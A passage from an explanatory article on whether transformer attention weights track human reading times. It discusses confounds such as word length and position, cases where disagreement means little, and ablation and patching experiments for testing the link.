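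| president | 9 | 340 ms | 17% |
| reservoir | 9 | 340 ms | 21% |

Across all eight words, reading time and attention have a Pearson correlation of 0.94, which would be an excellent result in any of the studies above. But among words of the same length, reading time doesn't help predict attention weight. Of the two short words people read for 100 milliseconds, one has a weight of 4% and the other 8%, and the same is true of the two they read for 140 milliseconds. The long words follow the same pattern.

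The partial correlation measures what is left of a correlation after removing the linear effect of a third variable. With h for the human reading times, m for the model's weights and l for word length, it is

r_hm·l = (r_hm − r_hl · r_ml) / √((1 − r_hl²)(1 − r_ml²))

In the example, length has a correlation of 0.98 with reading time and 0.96 with attention. The product of these two correlations is 0.94, the same as the correlation between reading time and attention, so the partial correlation controlling for length is zero.

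Mielczarek and Kallmeyer found something similar in real data. They trained a language model about the size of GPT-2 medium and calculated four measures of its attention at each word, such as how widely the weights were spread and how far back they reached. Reading times were roughly 3 milliseconds longer for each standard deviation increase in these measures, even after accounting for word frequency, length and surprisal. But once they added the word's position in the sentence, none of the four measures had a significant effect. A word late in a sentence has more words before it, so its attention can spread more widely and reach further back.

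The original effect may still be real. Mielczarek and Kallmeyer point out that readers may slow down at later positions because they have more to remember, and that attention may reflect the same demand. If so, controlling for position removes part of what the researchers wanted to measure. Similarly, Zou and colleagues note that words relevant to a question tend to be long content words, so controlling for length can also remove some of the effect of relevance. The correlation may therefore be too high without controls and too low with them.

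### When disagreement means little

Low agreement is just as easy to misinterpret. Suppose an article names Michigan twice, and the question asks for a state. Readers may find the first mention and stop, while a model draws mostly on the second. Their attention distributions would differ greatly, although they relied on the same fact. A transformer may also gather information about a sentence in the vector of the period at its end, then use that vector to answer. The period would have a high weight even though no reader looked at it. Dangal and Shakya similarly conclude that function words and punctuation contribute more through the information in their vectors than through the attention they receive.

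A model may not need the passage to answer a question. Malmaud and colleagues cite an earlier finding that RoBERTa could guess the answers to 47% of the questions in RACE, the source of the exam passages, without seeing the passage. When a model can answer from the options alone, its attention to the passage may have little influence on the answer, whether or not that attention resembles human reading.

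A model with low agreement may also have missed the relevant sentence or relied on a shortcut that will fail on other questions. To find out, researchers have to test its answers, for instance by changing the date in the passage from 1932 to 1952 and checking whether the answer changes too. If the model still answers 1932, it is not basing its answer on the passage, even if its attention resembles human gaze.

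### Changing one thing at a time

Experiments could separate these explanations better than further correlations on fixed texts and questions. The simplest approach is to keep the text and change the question. For two questions A and B about the same passage, one would compare the changes

h_i(A) − h_i(B) and m_i(A) − m_i(B)

where h_i is the readers' share for word i and m_i is the model's. Any contribution that depends only on the word and its position is the same for both questions, so it cancels out.

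In the sentence about the bridge, readers asked when it opened gave "bridge" 0.20 of their time and "1932" 0.42. Suppose other readers, asked what opened in 1932, give "bridge" 0.38 and "1932" 0.24, with no change for the other words. Subtracting the second group's shares from the first's gives changes of −0.18 for "bridge" and +0.18 for "1932". The attention head with even weights had a correlation of 0.93 with the first group, but only because the tokenizer split the date into three tokens. Its weights don't depend on the question, so its changes are all zero and it explains none of the difference between the two groups.

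OneStop would allow this test, but researchers would need a lot of data because subtracting one noisy average from another combines their noise. The subtraction may also not fully remove the effect of word length if relevance adds more reading time to long words than to short ones. If the changes did agree, the cause might simply be that people and models both favor words that appear in the question.

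Researchers could also keep the question the same and vary the text's difficulty, for example by using OneStop's simplified paragraphs. If people spend less time on the critical span in the simplified version but the model's share of attention on it stays the same, difficulty explains part of the reading time. A more precise test would replace one rare word in an irrelevant sentence with a common synonym. This should reduce the reading time for that word without affecting the answer, and researchers could check whether the model's attention to it also falls.

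Other experiments would intervene in the model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of language models, describes two main kinds of intervention. Ablation removes a component or sets it to zero or an average value, and patching replaces it with the corresponding component from a run on a different input. For example, one could hide the words that people looked at longest from the model, and compare the effect with hiding words of the same length and frequency that people read quickly. If hiding the words people looked at longest damages the answers more, reading time identifies something the model depends on beyond length and frequency. It would be better to hide several words at once than one at a time, because a fact may appear twice in the text.

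Patching could test whether attention is responsible for a model's response to the question. One would run the model on question A but insert the attention weights from its run on question B. If the answer shifts toward the correct answer to B, the weights carried some of the question's influence. Because the network itself produced these weights, the test partly meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to artificial weights. But the network would still combine them with vectors from the run on question A, so an unchanged answer would be hard to interpret.

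Researchers could use the same approach with people. They would find the words whose removal most often changes the model's answer, then hide those words from one group of new readers and hide other words of similar length and frequency from a second group. If the first group makes many more errors, people and the model need some of the same words, though they might combine them in different ways.
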